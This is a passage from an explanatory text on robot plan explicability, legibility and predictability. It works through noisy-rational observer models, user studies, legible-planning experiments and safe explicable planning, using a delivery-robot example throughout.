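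P(π) = exp(−β · gap(π)) / Σ exp(−β · gap(π′))

The delivery robot's routes have gaps of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, their weights are 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, which add up to 1.418. Dividing each weight by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.71 for the corridor, 0.26 for the lobby and 0.04 for the loop. The observer still thinks the corridor is the most likely route, but would not be very surprised to see the robot go through the lobby.

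| β | Corridor | Lobby | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |

When β is 0, every weight is 1 and all plans are equally likely. As β grows, the weight of any plan with a gap above zero approaches zero, while an optimal plan's weight stays at 1. The strict test is therefore the limiting case as β goes to infinity.

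The value of β depends on the unit of cost. If each step takes 2 seconds and the robot measures costs in seconds, all the gaps double, and β = 0.5 gives the probabilities that β = 1 gave before. A developer therefore cannot simply reuse the value of 2 from the maze experiments for a robot whose costs are in watt-hours. Baker and colleagues also apply β to the choice at each step instead of to whole plans. This makes no difference for the delivery robot, which has only one choice, but it can matter when a plan contains many choices.

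The formula can also fail if the robot's plans can be arbitrarily long. Suppose every action costs 1 and the number of plans triples with each additional step. With β = 1, an extra step multiplies a plan's weight by 0.37, so the total weight of all plans of a given length is about 1.1 times that of the plans one step shorter. The weights then add up to infinity and cannot be converted into probabilities. To avoid this, the modeller can choose a larger β or, as Sreedharan and colleagues do in their office example, forbid the robot to visit a cell twice.

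In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend noisy-rational models partly because a low β can represent an observer who cannot distinguish plans of similar cost. This helps with random misjudgements, but people can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In the hallway with three offices, the observer expects the robot to go to the nearest office first. The noisy-rational formula makes the optimal order the most likely one for any β above zero. With β = 1, the order this observer expects is about 55 times less likely than the optimal one. Lowering β brings the two probabilities closer together but never reverses their ranking. To predict this observer's expectations, the robot would need a model of how they plan.

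### An observer who may be wrong about the robot

A noisy-rational observer still has only one model of the robot and never doubts it. Sreedharan and colleagues instead describe an observer who considers several models and the possibility that none of them is right. They call this possibility the unknown-model hypothesis, M^0. For example, the observer might think that the robot is broken or has a task the observer doesn't know about.

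M^0 has to assign probabilities to plans, or the observer could not weigh it against the other models. Sreedharan and colleagues let it give the same small probability to every possible behaviour, as if the robot acted at random. This is the same as a noisy-rational model with β = 0. They define a plan's explicability score as proportional to the probability, after the observer has seen the plan, that one of the explicit models is right. Taking the score to be equal to that probability gives

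E(π) = 1 − P(M^0 | π).

For the delivery robot, suppose the observer has one explicit model, with costs 4, 5 and 7 and β = 1. They start with a probability of 0.9 that this model is right and 0.1 that it is not, and M^0 gives each route a probability of 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the score of a route is

E(π) = 0.9 · P(π) / (0.9 · P(π) + 0.1 · 1/3).

| Route | P(π) in the explicit model | 0.9 · P(π) | 0.1 · 1/3 | Score |
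|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.705 | 0.635 | 0.033 | 0.95 |
| Lobby | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| Loop | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.49 |

The observer's score starts at 0.9. If the robot takes the corridor, they become more confident that they understand it. If it takes the lobby, they become slightly less confident, and if it takes the loop, they think they are about as likely to be wrong about the robot as right. A route does not change their confidence if its probability in the explicit model is 1/3, because M^0 gives it the same probability.

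With only one explicit model, the scores always rank plans in the same order as the cost gap. The odds that the explicit model is right are 9 · 3 · P(π) = 27 · P(π) to 1, and P(π) falls as the gap grows. The Bayesian version adds a scale that depends on β and the observer's initial doubt. If β is very large, the corridor scores 0.96 and the other two routes score 0. If β is 0, all three score 0.9, because the observer considers them equally likely and learns nothing from seeing which one the robot takes.

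The initial doubt makes an even larger difference. If the observer gives M^0 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loop's score rises from 0.49 to 0.91. If they give it 0.3, the score falls to 0.20. The probability of the loop in the explicit model is 0.035 in all three cases, so the route is equally unexpected. The score therefore measures whether the observer still believes their model after seeing the plan, which is not quite the same as how surprised they are. A very confident observer can be very surprised by the loop and still believe that the robot's steps all cost the same.

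### Why the other plans and models matter

A plan's score depends on which other plans were available, as in the earlier example of the two buildings. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that adding better alternatives makes a plan less explicable, assuming the additions do not reduce the probability of choosing an optimal plan.

The exponential formula doesn't satisfy this assumption, and the result then depends on how M^0 treats the new plans. Suppose the observer at first believes the lobby is closed, so that only the corridor and the loop are valid in their model. The loop's probability is then 0.047. When they learn that the lobby is open, it falls to 0.035. What happens to the score depends on whether M^0 already included the lobby:

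| | Lobby closed in the explicit model | Lobby open |
|---|---|---|
| M^0 covers three routes throughout | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| M^0 covers only the routes the observer thinks are open | 0.46 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the loop becomes less explicable once there is a better alternative, as Sreedharan and colleagues argue it should. In the second row, it becomes slightly more explicable, because the new route also lowers the loop's probability in M^0 from 1/2 to 1/3, a larger relative drop than in the explicit model. The first version seems closer to what Sreedharan and colleagues have in mind, because an observer who doubts their whole model of the robot should also doubt that the lobby is closed to it.

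The other consequence concerns observers with more than one explicit model. Suppose they cannot decide whether narrow steps cost the robot 1 or 3 and give each possibility a probability of 0.45, leaving 0.1 for M^0. This differs from the earlier case in which the robot was unsure what the human believed, since here the human is unsure and the robot knows it. With β = 1, the contributions to the scores are as follows:

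| Route | From the model with equal costs | From the model with true costs | From M^0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.317 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| Lobby | 0.117 | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.84 |
| Loop | 0.016 | 0.394 | 0.033 | 0.92 |

The score depends only on the explicit models' total contribution. The loop gets almost all of its support from one model, while both models contribute noticeably to the lobby's 0.170. The lobby would score the same if one model had contributed all of it. A plan can therefore score well even if the observer doesn't know which model explains it, as long as at least one does.

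This makes the loop explicable, since an observer who already suspects that narrow steps are costly can make sense of it. Seeing the loop raises the probability they give to a model with costly narrow steps from 0.45 to 0.89. A faint suspicion is not enough. If the observer had started with a probability of only 0.01 for the true costs and 0.89 for equal costs, the loop would score 0.55, barely above the 0.49 it gets when they don't consider the true costs at all.

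### Three preliminary user studies

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2020 paper tested these ideas in three studies with participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each study used maps of a robot in an office and included a question to filter out people who had misunderstood the task.

The first study tested whether additional good plans make a suboptimal plan more surprising. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, one of which allowed more plans close to the expected straight line. They rated the robot's plan on each map from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The 22 people who passed the filter rated the plan 8.2 on average on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04).

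The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and only just significant. The study compared a single pair of maps, so some other difference between them could have caused the result. The filter kept only people who expected a straight line, so the result gives no evidence about the third of participants who gave another answer.

The second study tested whether it matters how many models support a plan. Participants learned that the robot was fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something they did not know about. One group saw the beginning of a plan that could lead to the coffee or the mail, and the other saw one that could lead only to the coffee. On a seven-point scale, average surprise was 2.2 among the 32 people left in the first group after the filter and 1.9 among the 31 left in the second. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4).

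Sreedharan and colleagues take this as consistent with their hypothesis, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The predicted scores were also too high to test the theory well. Their priors were 0.01 for M^0 and 0.445 for each of the two goals, which gave scores of 0.991 and 0.990. (The three priors add up to 0.90 rather than 1, but rescaling them would not change the scores, which depend on their ratios.) With such a low prior for M^0, almost any plan that suits one of the goals scores close to 1. Plans with more intermediate scores would have tested the theory more strictly.

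The third study connects explicability with legibility, which is how well a plan reveals the robot's goal. One group saw the robot take a roundabout path that ruled out fetching the mail, so it had to be fetching coffee if those were the only two possible goals. But 27 of the 30 people who remained after filtering answered that it was doing neither. The other group saw a more direct path, and 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee.

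This is the most striking of the three results, and it suggests that people give up their explicit models when a plan fits those models badly enough. But the instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the map showed a plant and a trash bin. Some participants may have decided that the robot was going to empty the bin, which would mean they had adopted a new explicit model rather than given up on having one. In the 2021 version of the work, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the studies as preliminary and call for further validation in more general settings.

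### Where the strict test is a good approximation

Optimality is a limiting case of noisy rationality, but the practical question for a robot is how close a real observer is to that limit. This depends on β, the number of other plans and their gaps. If β = 2, as in the first maze experiment, and the only alternative to an optimal route is two steps longer, the alternative has a probability of about 0.02. The strict test is a good approximation for such an observer. Short routes through a visible space often have this form, and the psychological evidence that observers expect efficiency is also strongest for these routes.

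Suppose that a task has one optimal plan and 100 others with a gap of 1. Each of the others is less probable than the optimal plan, but together they have a probability of 0.93, so the observer mostly expects the robot to do something the strict test rejects. Tasks such as moving ten parcels, clearing a table or tidying a kitchen can easily have this many near-optimal plans. It seems to be a mistake to use the test as a yes-or-no criterion for such tasks, since a robot could put a lot of extra effort into following the one optimal plan when the observer would have been just as content with many others.

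A different problem arises when people expect a robot to follow a convention. The drivers who wanted a self-driving car to signal before changing lanes were not counting its actions. If a modeller adds this rule to M_h^R, a plan that follows it can be optimal in that model. But the prediction that drivers will expect the signal then comes mainly from the questionnaire, and the psychological evidence that people expect efficient action offers little support for it.

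The Bayesian score handles near-optimal plans better than the strict test, but it is harder to compute for large tasks because it sums over all valid plans, while the strict test needs only an optimal one. Checking whether the observer could find a better plan may be more practical than checking whether one exists. For example, the robot could check whether omitting one action or swapping two neighbouring ones gives a better valid plan in M_h^R. For a plan of 50 actions, this means checking only 50 omissions and 49 swaps.

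This check would catch a pointless wait in the corridor but miss the loop, because no small change turns the loop into the corridor route. The robot would still have to compare routes separately. Researchers would also have to find out which improvements people notice.

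## How explicability differs from legibility and predictability

A person watching a robot often wants to know more than whether its behaviour is normal. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cooking dinner with a household robot. When the robot picks up a knife, you want to know what it will do with it, such as slice vegetables. You may then want to know which vegetable it will cut first, so that you can plan your own part of the work. The strict test provides neither piece of information, because it only checks whether the robot's behaviour fits what the observer already believes.

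Researchers call behaviour legible if it lets an observer work out the robot's goal, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal can work out what the robot will do next.

| Property | What the observer starts from | What the observer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | a model of the robot, including its goal | Does this behaviour fit my model? |
| Legibility | the actions so far and several possible goals | Which goal is the robot pursuing? |
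| Predictability | the actions so far and the goal | What will the robot do next? |

Legibility and predictability are both conditional probabilities. If p is the prefix that the observer has seen, G^R the robot's true goal, and q the way in which the robot will actually complete its plan, then

legibility(p) = P(G^R | p)

predictability(p) = P(q | p, G^R).

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues instead count the goals and completions that remain possible. A prefix is legible if it leaves few goals that the robot could still be pursuing, and predictable if it leaves few ways of completing the plan. Counting is simpler, but it gives an unlikely completion the same weight as a likely one. Suppose a prefix has two completions and one costs 5 more than the other. A noisy-rational observer with β = 1 gives the lower-cost one a probability of 0.993, so they are almost certain what comes next,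 although the count is still two.

### Experiments with a robot arm

The distinction between legibility and predictability comes from motion planning, where a robot chooses a path for its arm. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled the inferences behind both by assuming that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Their experiments supported the model's prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict.

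Legibility and predictability conflict when a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. The most efficient reaches for the two cups start out almost identically. If the arm swings out to the right first, the observer knows sooner that it is going for the right-hand cup, but the path is longer and differs from the one they would have pictured.

In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether this helps people who work with a robot. Their formula for the probability of a goal g can be written with the quantities from the test for single actions:

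P(g | p) ∝ P(g) · exp(−spent(p) − rest_g(p)) / exp(−C∗_g)

Here rest_g(p) is the lowest cost of reaching g from the current position, and C∗_g is the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. The fraction equals exp(−gap_g(p)), where gap_g(p) is the cost gap of the prefix if g is the goal, so the observer favours the goal for which the robot has wasted the least effort so far.

Eighteen people filled tea orders together with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so it helped to recognise the cup early. Every participant worked with three versions of the robot:

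- The "functional" version only had to reach the cup without a collision.
- The "predictable" version took the most efficient path.
- The "legible" version maximised the probability of the correct cup, with more weight on the beginning of the motion.

All motions took the same time. The main comparison used the third of four orders, when the cups stood close together and the participant did not know which one was next.

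Participants recognised the cup in 33% less time with the legible motion than with the predictable one (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, the two motions did equally well because an efficient reach already made the goal clear. The functional motion did much worse than either. But Dragan and colleagues deliberately chose the least legible of a small set of functional motions they had generated, so the study is weak evidence of how such motion does on average.

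The head start did not clearly speed up the work. Fifteen participants finished the order sooner with the legible motion, but the average difference from the predictable motion was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people guessed the right cup, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected than the efficient one, although Dragan and colleagues had assumed the opposite. Ratings for legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91, and some participants described the efficient motion as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues concluded that when a motion is easy to work with, people rationalise and come to believe that it is the one they expected.

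An online follow-up with 16 people supports this. They imagined the motion first, then watched both versions, and did not have to infer a goal. About 70% of the choices went to the efficient motion (p = 0.025). If each person had chosen only once, a 70% share could not give such a low p-value, so people presumably chose more than once, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Still, researchers who measure explicability with a questionnaire after a joint task should be careful, because a participant who reports that the robot moved as expected may only mean that it was easy to work with.

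### A second possible goal for the delivery robot

The delivery robot faces the same conflict if the observer does not know whether it is taking the parcel to the office or to a mailroom. The mailroom is 3 steps from the start, through a door that opens off the corridor after the second step. A one-way passage of 2 steps leads from the office to the mailroom. The three routes to the office are unchanged. The observer considers both goals equally likely and still thinks that every step costs 1.

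| First step into | Gap if the goal is the office | Gap if the goal is the mailroom | Probability of the office (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lobby | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Loop | 3 | 6 | 0.95 |

A robot that goes to the mailroom through the lobby takes 5 steps to reach the office and 2 more to reach the mailroom. The total of 7 is 4 more than the direct route takes. After the first lobby step, the probability that the office is the goal is therefore e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.95.

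The term C∗_g in the formula accounts for how far away each goal was at the start. After one step into the corridor, the mailroom is 2 steps away and the office is 3. An observer who compared only these distances would give the office a probability of 0.27 because it is further away. But the office was already one step further away at the start, and the robot has moved one step closer to both.

If the robot is going to the office, the corridor route passes the strict test, but the observer cannot tell the goal until the third step, when the robot has gone past the mailroom's door and the probability of the office rises to 0.95. The lobby route is one step too long to pass the strict test, but it reveals the goal immediately. The extra step might be worthwhile if somebody has to unlock the office before the robot arrives, but not if nobody is waiting for it.

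Counting the goals that a step fits does not work well for the lobby. The first lobby step fits neither goal if the observer considers only optimal plans, and both if they accept any valid plan. The lobby is informative only because the observer thinks it is a small detour for one goal and a large one for the other, and a count leaves out the size of the detour.

The observer can also be uncertain about something other than the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues define the legibility of any part of the robot's model as the probability that the observer gives to its true value. The observer in the previous section was unsure what narrow steps cost the robot. Seeing the loop made the true costs much more probable to that observer, while seeing the corridor would lower their probability from 0.45 to less than 0.01. The route that best fits the belief in equal costs is therefore also the least legible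 about the true costs.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a choice between following the human's model, as explicable behaviour does, and communicating the robot's model, as legible behaviour does. They point out that behaviour counts as legible or predictable only if the observer's conclusion is true, while an explicable plan can confirm a false belief. They write that such a plan could be called a white lie, since it is only meant to make the interaction easier. A commuter who steps around a delivery robot every morning may not mind, but a technician who has to plan the robot's routes would be better off knowing the truth.

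### Knowing the rest of the plan

An observer who knows the goal can guess the plan before the robot moves. Their best guess is the plan they consider most likely, which for a noisy-rational observer is always an optimal one. At this point, predictability and explicability differ only if there are several optimal plans. If there are six, for example, each passes the strict test for explicability, but the observer cannot give any of them a probability above 1/6.

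Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves on a grid and cannot go backwards. In one of their drawings, three plans are optimal and therefore explicable. One is predictable from its first step, because only one completion is possible after it. The other two share their first step, so the observer does not know which of them the robot has chosen until after the second.

Verma and colleagues include a similar case in their prompts for language models. A Fetch robot has to carry a block to a place it can reach by taking five steps left or five steps right. When the robot has picked up the block, the observer can't tell which way it will go. After it takes one step left, the observer knows the rest of its plan.

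A plan can also be predictable but inexplicable. In another grid drawing by Chakraborti and colleagues, the robot makes the detour that keeps its arm away from the wall. After the first step, there is only one likely way to finish, so the observer can predict the rest but may still wonder why the robot did not go straight to its goal. The delivery robot's loop is another example. If the observer knows that the goal is the office, the corridor, lobby and loop routes each have only one completion after the first step. All three therefore have a predictability of 1, although their gaps are 0, 1 and 3.

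If the observer does not know the goal, the robot's first step down the corridor leaves two likely ways to complete the plan, one ending at the office and one at the mailroom. In the framework of Sreedharan and colleagues, the observer averages over the possible models, so a plan that is perfectly predictable given each goal can be hard to predict when the goal is uncertain.

Fisac and colleagues turn the idea into a method of planning. They call a plan t-predictable if a human who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. For a plan π = ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩, the measure is

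P_t(π) = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | G, a₁, …, a_t).

With a noisy-rational observer, this becomes

P_t(π) = exp(−β · c(rest)) / Σ exp(−β · c(rest′)),

where c(rest) is the cost of the remaining actions, and the sum covers every way of reaching the goal from the same point. The cost of the first t actions cancels out. A planner that maximises P_t therefore gains nothing from an efficient beginning, and a 1-predictable planner would have no reason to prefer the corridor to the loop.

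In the paper's main example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 open. Starting at target 1 instead may look odd, but the observer can then be fairly sure that the robot will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The sum over all remaining orders grows quickly with the number of targets, so Fisac and colleagues also tried a sum over only the most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. When the plans differed, the shortcut's averaged 99% of the best possible t-predictability.

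Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people for an online experiment and analysed the answers of 200. Participants saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then clicked on the others in the order they expected the robot to visit them. They did this for three robots, which planned for t = 0, t = 1 and t = 2 respectively. People predicted the order significantly better when the robot planned for t-predictability, and the model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual ones. The researchers chose the 15 layouts in which they expected t-predictable planning to help most, so the average benefit across all layouts is probably smaller.

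They also ran a study with physical robots, in which participants steered a toy robot to the target they thought the autonomous robot would visit third. Compared with the robot that took the shortest route, participants did better with the t-predictable robot and preferred working with it.

### How far a legible plan may stray from an efficient one

In the mailroom example, the loop is exactly as legible as the lobby. Both routes reach the mailroom only through the office, so the gap for the mailroom is always 3 larger than the gap for the office. The formula depends only on this difference, so a loop of a hundred steps would also give the office a probability of 0.95.

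Sreedharan and colleagues consider this a flaw in earlier definitions of legibility. Those definitions assume that the robot's true goal is among the ones the observer has in mind, and that the observer never doubts this. The observer must then choose the goal for which the robot's path is least absurd, even if the path is absurd for all of them. As a result, a robot that maximises legibility may take a path that makes little sense for its own goal, because it makes even less sense for any other.

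They address this by including the unknown-model hypothesis M^0, which lets the observer conclude that none of the observer's models is right. Suppose the observer gives M^0 a prior of 0.1 and each goal 0.45, and that M^0 makes all three first steps equally likely. The following table uses the full noisy-rational probabilities with β = 1 instead of comparing only the best completion for each goal.

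| First step into | Probability of the office without M^0 | Probability of the office with M^0 | Explicability score with M^0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Lobby | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Loop | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

(The corridor is at 0.42 rather than 0.50 because the observer expects a robot bound for the mailroom to use the corridor 98% of the time, and a robot bound for the office only 71% of the time. A first step into the corridor is therefore slight evidence for the mailroom.)

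Adding M^0 changes the loop from one of the two most legible routes to the least legible. The observer still thinks the office is far more likely than the mailroom, but thinks it even more likely that the robot is doing something else.

Sreedharan and colleagues state as a property of their framework that inexplicable plans are also illegible. The explicability score counts all the explicit models, while legibility counts only those that have the true goal, so legibility can never be higher than the explicability score, as the last two columns of the table show. An illegible plan can still be explicable, since the corridor has an explicability score of 0.96 but leaves the goal ambiguous.

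How much this matters for moderate detours depends on the observer's prior for M^0. If that prior is only 0.001, the observer still gives the office a probability of 0.92 after the first step on the loop. But under M^0 an absurd path is as probable as a sensible one, while under either goal the probability of a detour falls exponentially with its length. If the loop had 14 steps instead of 7, the same observer would give the office a probability of only 0.05.

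People do seem to react this way. In the third user study in the previous section, almost everyone who saw the roundabout path rejected both known goals.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) addresses the same problem in motion planning. It limits how surprising a legible motion may become by confining the optimisation to a "trust region". In studies with novice users, legibility increased significantly within this region. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent. Limiting the cost gap to 1 would have a similar effect for the delivery robot, because it would allow the lobby but exclude the loop.

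A limit on the gap is easier to use than M^0 because the robot does not need to know how much the observer doubts their own models. But the designer has to choose the limit, and the right choice depends on how strong that doubt is. Both approaches require legible behavior to stay close to what the observer finds explicable.

Sreedharan and colleagues note that people who know the robot is trying to be legible may tolerate more inefficiency, because they can interpret a detour as a signal. This is an argument for allowing larger detours. Some participants in the tea study recognised that the robot's motion made the cup easier to identify, and one compared the start of the motion to pointing. This interpretation is natural for an arm, because people exaggerate their own gestures in the same way. It seems less likely that someone who saw a delivery robot leave the building would take it as a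 signal that the parcel is for the office.

Such an observer also needs a more complicated model, because they have to consider what the robot believes about them, and the robot has to consider that they do so. Sreedharan and colleagues leave this nested reasoning out of their framework, although they think a limited amount could be important for robots that communicate through their behaviour.

### What legibility costs in task planning

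In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) measured how much longer plans become when a planner makes them more legible. (The paper cites nothing newer than 2020, so the experiments may be several years older than its date.) They argue that the robot should calculate legibility in the observer's model of the robot, which is M_h^R in the notation used here. In their example, a rescue commander's map shows no obstacles. The robot's legible route heads clearly away from the other rooms, even though it crosses obstacles the commander does not know about.

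To compare goals, their simulated observer divides the cost of an optimal plan for each goal by the cost of the lowest-cost plan for that goal that includes the actions seen so far. The ratio is 1 if the robot has wasted nothing and approaches 0 as the waste grows. After the first lobby step, the ratio is 4/5 = 0.80 for the office and 3/7 = 0.43 for the mailroom. After the first step on the loop, the ratios are closer together, at 4/7 = 0.57 and 3/9 = 0.33, so this observer finds the loop less legible than the lobby. As the loop gets longer, both ratios approach 0 and the observer again cannot tell which goal is the right one.

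Persiani and Hellström tested ten problems in each of nine planning domains. For each problem, they picked the true goal at random from four candidates and generated up to 200 different plans for it. They then selected the plan with the highest value of

average legibility over all steps − γ · length of the plan,

where γ sets how strongly the planner prefers short plans. The table compares the selected plans with the optimal ones in five of the nine domains, for an observer who sees every action and with 200 candidate plans per problem. A value of 2 in a length column means that the selected plan was twice as long. The legibility columns compare a score, so a value of 2 there does not mean that the observer's probability for the true goal doubled.

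| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How much longer a plan must be to become more legible varies widely by domain. In the campus domain, plans that were 10% longer scored 32% higher on legibility, while in the grid domain plans had to be 35% longer to score 3% higher. Persiani and Hellström's conclusion that plans could always be made more legible by making them longer is true only of the averages, since the intrusion detection problems showed no gain when the observer saw every action.

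In the blocks and logistics domains, absurd detours were a practical problem, even with an observer who compares ratios. Without a penalty on length, the planner found loops of actions that raised the score, and the plans became three to six times as long as necessary. This is possibly because the score gives every step equal weight, so extra steps when the goal is already clear can raise the average. Averaged over all domains, increasing the number of candidate plans from 50 to 200 raised the legibility ratio from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also raised the length ratio from 1.36 to 2.09.

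When the penalty was too strong (γ = 0.1), the selected plans were about as short as the optimal ones but only 1% more legible. A designer would have to tune γ for each domain, and perhaps for each observer. When the simulated observer missed 80% of the information about the robot's actions, the gain in logistics fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while the gain in intrusion detection rose from 1.00 to 1.16.

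These tests had no human participants. In place of a human observer, they used the same formula to judge the plans that the planner had used to choose them, so the results measure the possible gain only if people reason as the formula assumes. Persiani and Hellström leave testing that assumption to future work.

### The same words with other meanings

Authors use these terms differently, and "predictable" causes the most confusion. Dragan and colleagues call a motion predictable if it matches what a collaborator who knows the goal would expect, and they generate such motion by minimising cost. This is close to an explicable plan in the strict sense. It corresponds to t-predictability with t = 0, when the observer must guess the whole plan in advance.

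| Term | Who uses it | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Functional motion | Dragan and colleagues | valid plan |
| Predictable motion | Dragan and colleagues | explicable plan |
| t-predictable plan | Fisac and colleagues | plan with high predictability after t actions |
| Predictability of task labels | Zhang and colleagues | predictability of the next task, not of the actions |
| Transparent plan | MacNally and colleagues | legible plan |

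Zhang and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, measure predictability with two labels for each action, one for the current task and one for the task the observer expects next. These labels are coarser than a prediction of the robot's next action. An observer who sees the delivery robot on any of its routes can label both the current and next tasks "deliver" and be right every time without knowing which way the robot will go.

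MacNally and colleagues call planning "transparent" when an observer can recognise the goal from the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues, and Persiani and Hellström, treat transparent planning as another name for legible planning. Outside this literature, people often call a system transparent if they can inspect how it reaches its decisions.

Fisac and colleagues use a weaker definition of "explicable", which requires only that some completion of the plan achieves the goal. By that definition, the loop is explicable at every step because it does lead to the office. The strict test also takes into account the cost of the completion.

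## What a robot can do when its best plan fails the test

The loop is the delivery robot's best route, but it fails the strict test because its gap is 3. The robot could take a route that is worse in its own model but looks better to the human. Someone could alter the building so that the same route is best in both models. Or the robot could tell the human how large a penalty narrow steps carry in its model, after which the loop would no longer look like a detour. The burden falls on the robot in the first case, on the building's owner in the second, and partly on the human in the third, who has to listen to the explanation.

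### Paying for a smaller gap

A robot that is willing to pay for explicability can choose the executable plan that minimises

C(π, M^R) + α · gap(π).

The weight α is the most the robot will add to its own cost to reduce the gap by 1. This is the compromise that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2015, with the cost gap as the distance.

| Route | Cost in M^R | Gap | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
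| Corridor | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Lobby | 9 | 1 | 9 + α |
| Loop | 7 | 3 | 7 + 3α |

The robot chooses the loop if α is below 1, the lobby if α is between 1 and 3, and the corridor if α is above 3. Switching from the loop to the lobby adds 2 to the plan's cost and removes 2 from the gap, so each unit removed adds 1 to the cost. Switching from the lobby to the corridor removes the last unit and adds 3 to the cost.

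Some reasonable compromises never have the lowest sum, whatever the value of α. Suppose a heavy door raises the lobby's cost to 11. The loop then has the lowest sum for α below 5/3, and the corridor has the lowest for α above 5/3. At 5/3 those two tie at 12, while the lobby's sum is 12.67. A designer who still prefers the lobby needs a different criterion, such as the smallest gap among plans that cost at most 11.

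An ordinary planner can do the search. Kulkarni and colleagues merge the two models into one with two copies of every fact, one for M^R and one for M_h^R. An action can occur in the merged model only if its preconditions are true in both copies, and it then changes both. If the planner uses the human's costs, the optimal plan of the merged model has the smallest gap of all plans valid in both models.

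Kulkarni and colleagues assume that every action costs 1, but their construction also works for the weighted sum. C∗(M_h^R) is the same for every plan, so the planner can ignore it and set each action's cost to its cost in M^R plus α times its cost in M_h^R. With α = 2, a narrow step costs 3 + 2 = 5 and an ordinary step costs 1 + 2 = 3. The corridor costs 20, the lobby 19 and the loop 21, so the planner correctly chooses the lobby.

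### Why safety needs its own limit

A weighted sum does limit what the robot pays, but the limit has little to do with danger. The winning plan's sum is no higher than the sum for the robot's own optimal plan, π∗. It follows that

C(π, M^R) − C∗(M^R) ≤ α · gap(π∗).

The odder the robot's best plan looks, the worse the plan it may choose instead. If the best plan is invalid in the human's mental model, as the rescue robot's is, its gap is infinite, and there is no limit on how much worse the alternative may be.

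*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the danger with a robot arm that hands a box to a person. It can put the box at A, which is closer to the person but next to a cup of water, or at B. A is fine if the cup is empty, but if the cup is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock. The person cannot see whether the cup is full and expects A in both cases, so a robot that gives too much weight to expectations will choose A even when the cup is full.

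Their remedy is to take the robot's costs out of the sum and turn them into a constraint. They work with policies, which specify an action for every state, and with returns, which are rewards added up over time with later ones discounted. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the human's model, subject to

return in M^R ≥ δ · best possible return in M^R,

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. The condition has to be true from every state, so it also applies at every later point of the execution.

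As written, the condition works when returns are positive. If a robot only has costs, its best return is negative, and multiplying that by a δ below 1 sets a minimum that even the best policy fails to meet. For the delivery robot, the corresponding condition is C(π, M^R) ≤ C∗(M^R)/δ. With δ = 0.7, the cost limit is 7/0.7 = 10, which excludes the corridor and leaves the lobby as the most explicable route. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 14 and the corridor is allowed, while with δ = 0.9 only the loop remains.

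There may be no single best policy, because one can look better to the human from some states and another from others. Hanni and colleagues therefore search for a Pareto set, which contains every safe policy that no other safe policy beats. (To beat a policy, another must be at least as good in the human's model from every state and better from at least one.) The search has two parts:

1. In each state, it discards any action whose return in M^R is below δ times the best available there, even if the robot acts optimally afterwards. Hanni and colleagues prove that this never removes a safe policy.
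2. It starts from the robot's optimal policy and changes one action at a time to one that is no better for the robot. When a policy violates the limit, the search abandons that branch. Among the safe policies, it keeps those that no other beats in the human's model.

They prove that this search finds every policy in the Pareto set. Because an exact search is often too slow, they also offer a greedy version that finds one policy in the set, and approximations that treat similar states alike. They report that the approach was effective in simulations and in experiments with a physical robot, and that discarding actions early saved computation.

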